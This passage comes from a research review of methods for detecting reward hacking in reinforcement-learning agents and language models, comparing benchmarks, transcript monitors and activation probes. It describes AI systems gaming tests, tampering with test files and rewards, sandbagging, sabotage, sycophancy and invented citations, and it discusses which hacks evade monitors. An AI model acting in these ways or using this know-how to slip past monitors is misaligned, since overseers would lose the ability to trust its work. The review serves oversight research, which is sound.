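| Reward tampering | Statistics of the rewards | 72.1% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| Proxy optimisation | Proxy and true reward | 78.9% | 83.4% | 0.82 |
| Objective misalignment | Sequence of actions | 77.6% | 81.2% | 0.80 |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores | 75.1% | 79.8% | 0.79 |
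| Wireheading | Checksums and system calls | 81.2% | 84.7% | 0.83 |
| All six combined | All of the above | 78.4% | 81.7% | 0.81 |

The combined figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. If 1% of episodes contained a hack, about 12% of the flags would be correct. The AUROC is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a detector with this recall and false-positive rate would normally have an AUROC of about 0.88 or more. The paper also gives the combined AUROC as 0.86 elsewhere.

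The results for the rarer categories are much less certain than they look. Specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment made up 89.7% of the hacks. If each hack belongs to one category, that leaves about 47 episodes for tampering, exploitation and wireheading together. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a 2026 follow-up by the same team, reports a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for recall on tampering. Even if all 47 episodes were tampering, sampling error alone would make the margin about 12 points.

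The follow-up also examines 50 false alarms and 50 misses. Useful exploration caused 42% of the false alarms. One simulated robot tried running backwards, which triggered the objective misalignment detector but eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. Random variation in rewards set off the tampering detector, causing another 28% of the false alarms. Among the misses, 38% were specification gaming too subtle to cross the threshold, and 26% were exploits that the six categories did not cover.

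### Did each detector catch its own kind?

The detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimisation caught few hacks that the other detectors missed. When Shihab and colleagues removed the specification gaming detector, overall recall fell by only 1.9 points. Specification gaming made up 39.8% of the hacks and its detector had a recall of 87.1%, so overall recall could have fallen by about 35 points if no other detector had caught those hacks. Removing the proxy optimisation detector could have lowered recall by about 26 points but lowered it by 3.2.

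The other detectors must have caught most of the same hacks, unless the researchers also adjusted the voting thresholds. The larger effect was on precision, which fell by 6.3 points without the specification gaming detector and 5.0 without the proxy optimisation detector. Only these two detectors use the true reward, and either could partly replace the other. Removing any one of the other four lowered precision by less than 2 points. This suggests that access to the true reward mattered more than having a separate algorithm for each category.

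The comparison with general-purpose detectors has the same problem. The six detectors together had an F1 score of 80.0%, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The best general method in the 2025 paper scored 69.6%. It was a neural network that learned to reconstruct normal episodes and flagged those it reconstructed badly. But it used only states, actions and rewards, while the six detectors also had the true reward, so the extra 10 points may come from that additional information.

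A fairer comparison is with a random forest, a standard classifier, which the researchers trained on features from their own framework and the experts' labels. It scored only 60.0%, which favours separate detectors. But it also did worse than three general methods that used no labelled hacks. A supervised classifier with better features should usually beat those methods, so the random forest was probably a weak example of what one detector can do.

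### The true reward and the labels

Three researchers and two industry practitioners defined the true reward by proposing objectives for each environment and rating them over three rounds until they agreed. Their measures included game completion for Atari and energy efficiency for the robots. A program can calculate such measures in a simulator, but an operator without a measure of the true objective cannot use the two most important detectors in this form. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the framework requires a well-defined true objective.

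The categories also overlap. The taxonomy describes reward tampering as "direct manipulation of reward signal" and gives "direct reward signal modification" as an example of wireheading. It lists an agent that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing as specification gaming, but in the follow-up the objective misalignment detector flagged this behavior because the agent paused so often.

Categories can still help with repairs. According to *AI Finds A Way*, a flawed reward generally needs a new reward, while a bug in the environment usually needs a change to the environment. An operator who knows only that an episode is suspicious has to work out whether to change the reward or the environment.

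For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, the researchers counted an episode as a hack if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They recognised that this was circular, so they calculated precision and recall only on the expert-labelled episodes. The rule is also poorly suited to testing specialised detectors, because it labels a hack as honest if only one or two detectors flag it.

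In 18.3% of the 13,091 episodes, only one or two detectors raised a flag. The researchers reviewed 50 of these episodes and judged 44% to be mixtures of several kinds of hacking and 32% to be new kinds, such as losing early on purpose to mislead an opponent. The other 24% were false alarms. If that sample is representative, the three-vote rule wrongly labelled about 14% of all the episodes as honest.

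### The Evaluator Stress Test

The follow-up's main proposal is the Evaluator Stress Test, which checks whether a high score stays high after changes that should not matter. If a simulated robot's score drops sharply after a slight change to the physics, the robot was probably exploiting a bug. For a language model, the test changes an answer's format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Separately, it paraphrases the content or extracts its key points while keeping the format. A judge model scores every version.

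Let Δfmt be the original score minus the average score after five format changes, and let Δcnt be the same quantity for five content changes. The test calculates

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends more on format than on content, and the researchers flag answers with G above 0.6.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* gives two examples. One is a clear, concise summary that the judge rated 8.1 out of 10 and people rated 7.9. It had a Δfmt of 0.08 and a Δcnt of 0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, and the summary passes. The other is a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings, which the judge rated 8.2 and people rated 5.1. Its values were 0.31 and −0.12. Ignoring ε,

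G = 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) = 0.31 / 0.19 ≈ 1.63.

This is above the threshold, as it should be, but the paper states that G always lies between 0 and 1. That is true only if neither difference is negative, and here Δcnt is negative because changing the content raised the score.

A negative value can also reverse the verdict. If Δcnt had been −0.40, G would have been 0.31/(−0.09), or about −3.4, and the answer would have passed even though it depended heavily on format. Counting negative differences as zero would prevent this.

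The formula also doesn't account for how large the differences are. An answer with a Δfmt of 0.02 and a Δcnt of 0.01 has a G of about 0.67, so the test flags it even though its format hardly affects the score. Such small values may be common, because automatic checks require the altered content to keep nearly the same meaning, and a good judge should give a good answer and its paraphrase similar scores.

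### Results on language models

For language models, the team combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and one that checks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. The researchers trained models under 32 conditions, varying the task, model size, training method and judge. They also had people label 1,200 pairs of responses.

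The paper's headline result is 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures cover only the condition in which the smaller model wrote summaries and GPT-4 judged them. Across all 1,200 pairs, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%. The combined system had an F1 score of 73.4%, compared with 69.4% without the stress test and 53.4% for a detector that used only response length.

The strongest evidence that different hacks need different detectors comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers collected 150 examples of each of three exploits that do not depend on format: confidently stating false information, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and inventing citations. The table gives each detector's recall.

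| Type of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | All detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false information | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test misses most of the last three because an invented citation is just as convincing in a paragraph as in a bulleted list. The correlation tracker can catch an invented citation because people rate the answer lower than the judge does. These examples all count as gaming a judge, so even one kind of reward hacking can need more than one detector.

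The paper describes the correlation tracker as needing no more human labels after its initial calibration, but measuring how well a judge agrees with people on new answers requires people to rate some of them. The timing of the tracker's alarms is also unclear. The protocol reserves the first five training checkpoints for calibration, yet the paper reports alarms at the third and fourth.

In their CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues used their log-reading agent to catch format exploitation without human ratings. The exploitation spread slowly in that run, probably because the small model being trained had trouble producing the rewarded format. Even when told to use the format, it did so in only 66% of attempts.

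### What carried over between domains?

The follow-up counts a component as transferring directly if, without modification, it keeps at least 90% of its performance in the new domain. By this standard, correlation tracking transferred, with an AUROC of 0.82 in reinforcement learning and 0.80 on language models. The perturbations did not, because a change to a robot's physics has no equivalent in a written answer. The researchers had to design new perturbations and new checks that these preserved the answer's meaning.

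However, the idea of tracking correlation transferred more than a finished detector did. In reinforcement learning, the tracker raised an alarm only when the correlation fell by more than 0.5. On language models, it used a threshold based on normal variation, which corresponded to a fall of 0.15 with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over training, a drop of 0.23, so the original threshold would never have raised an alarm.

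The detectors also transferred unevenly between reinforcement learning environments. When the researchers trained the framework on one type of environment and tested it on another, its F1 score fell by roughly 10 to 15 points. The two detectors that use the true reward lost 8–12% of their performance. The exploitation detector lost 22%, because the range of normal scores in one game is a poor guide to the range in another.

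The follow-up provides no evidence that stress tests work in reinforcement learning, because its results there do not test the new method. It reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the Evaluator Stress Test on 2,156 episodes. The 2025 paper reported the same figures for the six detectors, on the same number of expert-labelled episodes. The results by category are also identical, and none of the six algorithms changes the physics to see whether the score persists.

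### Different weaknesses within one kind

In a survey, Wang and colleagues describe the stress test as covering surface features such as formatting and length. They argue that chasing these features one at a time is "ultimately unsustainable" because models keep finding new ones.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, illustrates the difficulty. It tested five process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer. The researchers altered 4,687 mathematical solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged, by adding redundant steps, reordering steps or inserting confident words such as "clearly". If a model averages its step scores, adding four restatements that each score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the solution's score from 0.6 to 0.75.

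The researchers separately measured how often the score rose and how much its correlation with correctness fell, instead of using a ratio like G. These two effects don't always occur together. Adding steps slightly lowered the average score from a model called Math-Shepherd and reduced the correlation from 0.38 to 0.25. A test based only on the average score would have missed the drop in correlation.

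The reward models also had different weaknesses. Reordering steps did the most damage to Math-Shepherd, while adding steps made Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raise its score for 47.6% of solutions by more than a tenth. The best of three simple detectors took the lower of the reward model's score and a language model's score, and reached an AUROC of 0.72 on Math-Shepherd. Another detector, which penalised long solutions, helped against added steps but could not catch reordering because it leaves the length unchanged.

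## Can one language model reading transcripts catch every kind?

Shihab and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for each category of hack. A language model that reads transcripts doesn't need separate algorithms, because an operator can give it any transcript and ask whether the agent cheated. Quan and colleagues tested this approach broadly with their RH-Detect benchmark, whose eleven datasets contain 92,761 records in six categories of behaviour.

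The six categories are reward tampering, deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), output style gaming (such as padding an answer), evaluation gaming (passing an automatic check without a real solution) and environment exploitation (interfering with the surrounding system, for example by changing a time limit).

The main experiment uses only six of the eleven datasets and omits transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves 5,021 items. Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. METR (2025) collected MALT from its own tests of AI models, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE.

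| Dataset | Items | Contents | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Short tasks that state how the answer will be scored | Language model |
| Realistic Reward Hacks | 1,605 | Answers to coding and literary questions | None |
| TRACE | 517 | Conversations with a coding agent | People |
| MALT | 419 | Agents working on software and research tasks | People |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | The number puzzle with an editable test | Fixed rule |
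| Reward Hacking Prompts | 100 | Computing tasks with the expected answers in a readable file | Language model |

Six language models read the items with the same prompt, which asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the transcript flagged as a possible hack. Quan and colleagues counted an answer of 50 or more as a flag.

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC on the pooled items, 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.960. Qwen flagged 3.5% of honest items, and Gemini flagged 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano was the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.817, and it flagged 35% of honest items. Running one model on the whole test cost less than $5, so such a detector is cheap enough to use on short transcripts.

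A pooled AUROC includes comparisons between hacks from one dataset and honest items from another, which may be easier to tell apart than items from the same dataset. When Quan and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, Gemini scored 0.951 and Qwen scored 0.943.

### What the categories contain

Accuracy varied widely between categories. The table leaves out sycophancy, which appears only in RH-Detect's multiple-choice questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before it could read the MALT transcripts.

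| Category | Items | Accuracy of the four stronger models | Accuracy of GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 334 | 98–100% | 58% |
| Output style gaming | 2,261 | 91–95% | 66% |
| Deception | 407 | 90–92% | 90% |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 79–92% | 86% |
| Environment exploitation | 43 | 54–72% | 79% |

The low figures for environment exploitation are uncertain because there are at most 43 items. A model that classified 31 of 43 correctly (72%) has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%. GPT-5 Nano's apparent lead over the next-best model is only three items.

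The near-perfect figures for tampering are based on 334 items, all from the number puzzle, and the hacks all remove the same check from the test file. This is strong evidence that the models can recognise one hack in one environment, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a false input file or a submitted program that alters the grader while running.

The deception items all come from MALT. The positive examples are runs in which an agent deliberately underperformed or sabotaged its task, usually because the researchers told it to. Deliberate failure normally lowers the score, so it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sabotage could be subtler.

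The categories therefore also differ in which dataset they come from. The results fit the idea that a detector's performance depends on the kind of hack, but differences in performance could also come from how each dataset's builders produced and labelled their examples.

### Why were the tool-use transcripts harder?

The four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets. Their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Their AUROC was also 0.08 to 0.12 lower, so a better threshold would not have closed the gap. GPT-5 Nano, however, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE.

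The harder datasets contain long records of tool use, which may be hard to follow, but Quan and colleagues do not conclude that this explains the gap because the two groups of datasets differ in many other ways. They contain different tasks and different mixtures of hacks, and their builders used different methods to produce the hacks and check the labels. About three-quarters of all the items have labels that neither a person nor a fixed rule confirmed, and all of those items are in the easier group. Most of the hacks in those items came from models told to hack, which may have made the hacks more blatant.

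Deception accounts for 407 of MALT's 419 items, and the four stronger models classified 90–92% of these correctly, close to their 88–96% on the easier datasets. Their combined accuracy on MALT and TRACE was 76–83%, so, given the published counts, they must have classified only about 65–75% of the TRACE transcripts correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy from the easier datasets therefore comes from TRACE. MALT also consists of tool-use transcripts, so length and tool use probably don't fully explain the drop.

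This comparison provides little evidence about very long runs. The 32,000-token limit removed 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts that Quan and colleagues had selected, and an agent that works for a day can produce a record far longer than that limit.

### The TRACE benchmark

TRACE stands for Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments. Deshpande and colleagues based its taxonomy on the six categories of Shihab and colleagues, adapted it to programming and divided it much more finely, into 54 types of hack. The types belong to four families:

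| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Test suite exploitation | Deleting a failing test, or storing answers to the visible tests |
| Solution quality degradation | Adding pointless comments, or using a needlessly slow method |
| Context exploitation | Searching the web for the exact problem and copying a solution |
| Execution environment hacks | Filling a cache with the expected results before the tests run |

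Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, including simulated tool calls and results. It was instructed to make each hack emerge gradually and to keep it subtle enough that a reader would have to follow several turns to notice it. It also wrote honest transcripts on similar subjects, in which the agent did the work properly. Three software engineers then reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81% of them. The final collection has 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 honest ones, averaging 26 messages each.

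Deshpande and colleagues gave models either one transcript at a time or a group of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. This measure is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying hacks and one for identifying honest transcripts, and not recall, as its name suggests. On the full collection, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and one that flagged transcripts by coin toss would score about 50%.

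The 45% is therefore a very poor result, and it is hard to reconcile with the 65–75% accuracy that cheaper models apparently reached on the same transcripts in RH-Detect. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The prompt that Deshpande and colleagues published instructs the model to compare several transcripts and find outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. Some of the improvement from 45% to 63% may have come from giving the model a task that matched its instructions.

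Comparing transcripts could itself still help. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it made no false accusations but missed most hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten. Seeing honest work may help a model judge what is normal. Training also often produces groups of transcripts, because common reinforcement-learning methods have a model attempt each task several times.

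The models did better when 90% of the attempts in a group were honest than when 25% were. So during training, comparing attempts within a group would help least once a hack had spread to most of them. Comparing early attempts with late ones, as the log-reading agent in the CHERRL experiments did, avoids this problem.

### Hacks that depend on meaning

Deshpande and colleagues also distinguish syntactic hacks from semantic ones. A syntactic hack manipulates how the evaluation works and tends to leave a recognisable pattern, such as an altered test. A semantic hack meets the requirements but defeats their intent, so detecting it requires understanding what the user wanted.

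They compared the two using a "Match Rate", which measures how often a model that flagged a hack also described the right type. The rate was between 0.6 and 0.95 for the syntactic types and between 0 and 0.4 for the semantic ones. This shows that models struggle to describe semantic hacks, but they may flag more of them than they can explain. Kezendirane's monitors showed that a model can do one without the other. One flagged an unlisted exploit for the wrong reason, and another described it correctly but did not flag it.

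A review of 34 transcripts per model found three common reasons for missing a hack. Some models cleared the agent because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, and others because the agent had been open about the shortcut. Many treated the hack as poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt didn't change this.

The last of these may not always be a mistake, because a detector's verdict can differ from some of the labels even when it has read the transcript correctly. TRACE counts copying blocks of code instead of writing a loop as a type of hack, although programmers do this for reasons unrelated to any score. The engineers who reviewed the transcripts also rejected more examples in the subjective categories.

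### Does a detector need the agent's reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning often shows why it took a shortcut, but an operator may not have access to that reasoning. For example, only 4,426 of MALT's 10,919 runs include a reasoning trace.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a detector performs without it. They told three models to look for ways to pass a task's tests without solving the task as intended, and collected 3,632 hacks in 331 environments where agents work through the command line. In the most common type, the agent's program passed every test but contained no real logic. Other agents replaced system programs or read the answers from the verifier's source code.

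GPT-5.4 then gave each transcript a suspicion score. It read the hacks in three versions and compared them with 2,352 legitimate runs.

| Version of the hacking transcript | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the recall at this strict threshold almost halved.

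Rewriting the reasoning reduced detection most for hacks that resemble legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happens to pass the tests or a solution that satisfies the letter of the specification but violates its intent. The commands in these runs may look much like an honest agent's, which would leave more of the evidence in the reasoning. Detection also varied by agent. With only actions and results, the AUROC was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.95 for those by GPT-5.4.

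These figures have some weaknesses. Bercovich and colleagues apparently altered only the hacking transcripts, since the legitimate ones had the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons. Missing commentary could itself have made the judge more or less suspicious. All the legitimate runs had succeeded, so the experiment didn't test how often the judge would flag an honest failure. Agents that had been told to hack also had little reason to hide it in their reasoning, which may have made the complete transcripts unusually easy to judge.

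METR found that letting monitors read the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking in MALT, where the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96. Its explanation is that a hack has to appear in what the agent does, usually in its code, whereas deliberate underperformance may leave no trace there. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual also had little effect. These results are compatible with the Terminal Wrench finding if MALT's hacks were mostly obvious in the code and more of Terminal Wrench's looked like ordinary work.

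Whether the reasoning in a transcript helps also depends on the detector. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 items, while GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. In a separate test on nearly all the items, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 0.779 to 0.849. A small model may perform far enough below the best possible level that a shorter transcript helps it.

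Another way to shorten a transcript is to have a model quote the most suspicious passages and then judge only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash did almost as well this way, with an AUROC of 0.958. When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for it, the AUROC dropped to 0.879.

### Does training make a detector more general?

The detectors discussed so far were general-purpose language models with no special training. Training one on labelled hacks improves detection on familiar data. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an item contained a hack, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new items from the same six datasets.

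In a harder test, the model has to detect hacks from a dataset it has never seen. Quan and colleagues trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once.

| Dataset left out of training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Reward Hacks | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
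| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Reward Hacking Prompts | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

The average rose by 0.036, but most of that came from one dataset, and performance on School of Reward Hacks became much worse. School of Reward Hacks is also the largest dataset, so leaving it out gave the model the fewest training examples. That could explain a small gain but not a decline, so the model must have learned something from the other datasets that made it worse on this one.

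Training also made the model's mistakes more confident. Its average log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. An operator would therefore have to recalibrate the model's probabilities before using them to decide which runs to review first.

The results for TRACE and MALT are hard to interpret because the trained detector read at most 4,096 tokens. It read only the beginning and end of longer transcripts, so it would not have seen a hack in the middle.

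Training the detector on either free text or multiple choice made it nearly perfect on that format but no better than guessing on the other. In the multiple-choice items, a model picks between answers, one of which would earn a higher reward for the wrong reason. Training on these items raised the AUROC on similar questions from 0.587 to 0.999 but lowered it on free text from 0.783 to 0.492. Training on free text lowered the AUROC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445.

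Quan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accurate probabilities instead of training it on a single word. When they left School of Reward Hacks out of training, the AUROC on that dataset rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant. This avoided the large drop in AUROC, though they tried it only once.

These experiments used one small model, and a larger one might generalise better. Still, they suggest that testing a trained detector on data like its training data can be misleading. The free-text detector looked almost flawless on such data but would have failed on sycophancy, which RH-Detect contains only in multiple-choice form.

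### False alarms at scale

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests on MALT with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, which METR had used, and with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the deliberate underperformance. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the logs at all.

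In November 2026, the news site OpenTools reported in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking in this study. It also reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags would be correct. A detector with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs contained hacks.

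Hacks may be rarer than that. *Occamy-1.0* is a language model for workplace tasks. Its developers audited 4,352 agent runs and confirmed four hacks, all on the same task (*Occamy-1.0*, 2026). On those runs, a detector with the same error rates would probably catch all four hacks and raise about 217 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If reward hacking were that common, about 29% of the detector's flags would be correct.

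The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. If a person reviews each flag, a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time. But some evaluators act on flags directly. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index began giving a score of zero in August 2026 to attempts flagged as hacks on one of its benchmarks. An honest agent that is wrongly flagged on that benchmark loses credit for its attempt.

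Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate is possible even when most individual flags are wrong. If r is the detector's recall, a its false-positive rate and f the share of runs it flags, the share of runs that contain hacks is

p = (f − a) / (r − a).

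If a detector with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.9% of runs, then about 2% of all runs contain hacks. But this estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 4%, about 3% of runs would contain hacks, and if it were 6%, about 1% would. Since error rates differ so much between datasets, an operator would need to measure the false-positive rate on honest runs from the system being monitored.

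The 98% recall may also be too optimistic. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using automated classifiers. People then reviewed the results. Hacks that all of these searches missed are not in the dataset, and they are probably the hardest for an auditor to catch.

METR ran into these problems when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Its investigators reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This resembles the failure in TRACE, where models cleared an agent because it was open about taking a shortcut.

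### The kinds these datasets leave out

The table compares the six kinds of hacking and related failure described at the start with the contents of RH-Detect, TRACE and Terminal Wrench. RH-Detect also has six categories, but they are not the same six.

| Kind | Coverage in the three collections |
|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | Partial, mainly padded or superficially styled answers |
| Specification gaming | Good for programming tasks |
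| Reward tampering | Present in all three, but only the number puzzle in RH-Detect's main test |
| Reward-model overoptimisation | Only possible symptoms, such as padding and sycophancy |
| Goal misgeneralisation | None |
| Multi-agent exploitation | None |

The proxy gaming examples are easier to detect than many real cases because the transcript often includes the proxy. Tasks in School of Reward Hacks state how the answer will be scored, so a judge can see that the answer targets the score. When a model exploits a learned reward model, the transcript does not normally describe that reward model's faults, so a judge may be unable to tell whether a long answer results from overoptimisation or is what the user needed.

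Detecting the last two kinds requires other evidence, such as linked records from several agents or a model's internal activations, so adding more single-agent transcripts would not cover them.

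## Do different kinds leave a common trace inside the model?

A deleted test and a flattering answer look different in a transcript, but a model that produces either one might represent in its activations that it will earn the score even though it hasn't done the task. If so, one probe could catch both kinds of hack. In the earlier two-signal example, every kind would then raise the same signal, so a shared detector would lose little recall.

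A model that learns to hack one kind of task may start to hack others, but this does not mean that a detector trained on one kind of hack will recognise the others. For example, training on faulty tests might make a model more willing both to cheat at programming and to flatter users, but through separate internal changes. A probe that had learned only the programming change would miss the flattery.

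### Does hacking spread between tasks?

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that training a model on some kinds of reward hacking can increase others. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each question five times and trained it on the highest-scoring answer, using four datasets that rewarded behaviour such as agreeing with the user. After 15 rounds, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on four other datasets. The increase was 1 percentage point on a task where an email assistant could hide a message accusing it of wrongdoing, and 19 points on a task where the model chose between a sound program and one written only to pass the tests. All the tasks were multiple-choice and easy to game. After training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often how its answer would be evaluated, which could help it hack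 many different tasks.

The School of Reward Hacks dataset, part of RH-Detect, comes from a 2025 study in which models that learned to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways.

Whether hacking spreads also depends on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types of programming exploit and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. The two models had become about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them without being asked.

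### Do detectors spread in the same way?

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of spread in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained language models to exploit reward models in three ways: gaming code tests, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing overly long responses. They also trained a detector for each exploit.

Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. But a detector trained on sycophancy transferred poorly to code gaming, with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on code. Detectors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. This suggests that some kinds of hacking share a trace but that no single trace covers all three.

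These detectors read the reward model's activations, not the hacking model's, so the results don't rule out a common trace inside the hacking model. They do show that widespread hacking behaviour is poor evidence for a general detector.

Probes that read the hacking model itself have a different weakness, as they may learn to recognise how a model was trained. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three language models on School of Reward Hacks. It trained its monitor on activations from models fine-tuned entirely on hacks and models fine-tuned on none, then tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of hacks and ordinary examples. The monitor's training labels recorded which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack.

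That difference matters because a model's internal state and its actions can diverge. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) placed fine-tuned models in a text-based game that offered ways to cheat. Of the Qwen models, the one trained only on hacks had the highest average hack activation, but one trained on a half-and-half mixture exploited the game much more, with an exploit-action rate of 0.45. An operator who ranked the models by activation would have misjudged which was most dangerous.

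### HackTrace and the choice of labels

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled individual runs instead. It collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B wrote programs over up to three turns, receiving test results after each failed attempt. The agent could edit the test file in one version of the task but not in the other. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. In an audit of 305 runs, a person agreed with 97% of the labels.

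The main probe gives each token a score based on activations from two of the model's layers, then averages the eight highest scores. This works better than averaging over the whole response, perhaps because the evidence is concentrated in a few places. Meek and colleagues also saw their own probe's readings swing sharply shortly before a hack.

The best detector that didn't need an extra run of the language model combined activations with simple features of the finished files, such as whether the tests changed. It had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. This AUROC compares only runs on the same problem, so the detector gains nothing from knowing which problems are easy to hack. The main probe alone scored 0.987, and the file features alone scored 0.985. The activations added useful evidence, but most hacks in this environment could also be detected without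 looking inside the model.

The training labels made a much larger difference. An agent that deletes a failing test has attempted a hack even if another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise all such attempts and others only successful exploits, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The table gives AUROCs for the tasks with editable tests.

| Detector | Finding attempts, trained on attempts | Finding attempts, trained on successes | Finding successes, trained on attempts | Finding successes, trained on successes |
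|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.968 |
| Probe using average and last-token activations | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.752 | 0.987 |
| Features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.782 | 0.833 |

An AUROC of 0.303 is worse than guessing, so the probe usually ranked attempted hacks below honest runs. This happened because the probe was trained to detect successes, and under 3% of the attempts in the training data succeeded. The rest were labelled as innocent, so the probe learned to treat a tampered test file as a sign of innocence. When the agent could not edit the tests, about 79% of attempts succeeded, and the choice of labels mattered much less. The figures for detecting successful hacks are less certain, because the test set had only 333 of them and 80% came from three problems.

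The agents' prompts permitted shortcuts, so a detector could recognise that instruction instead of the behaviour, a weakness that also affected the collusion probes. But honest and hacking runs on the same problem had the same prompt, so the instruction could not separate them. Jiang and colleagues also removed the permission from the version with protected tests, and the rate of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. Without retraining, their activation probes caught 70–86% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged at most 0.3% of the honest runs.

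### Hacks the probe had not seen

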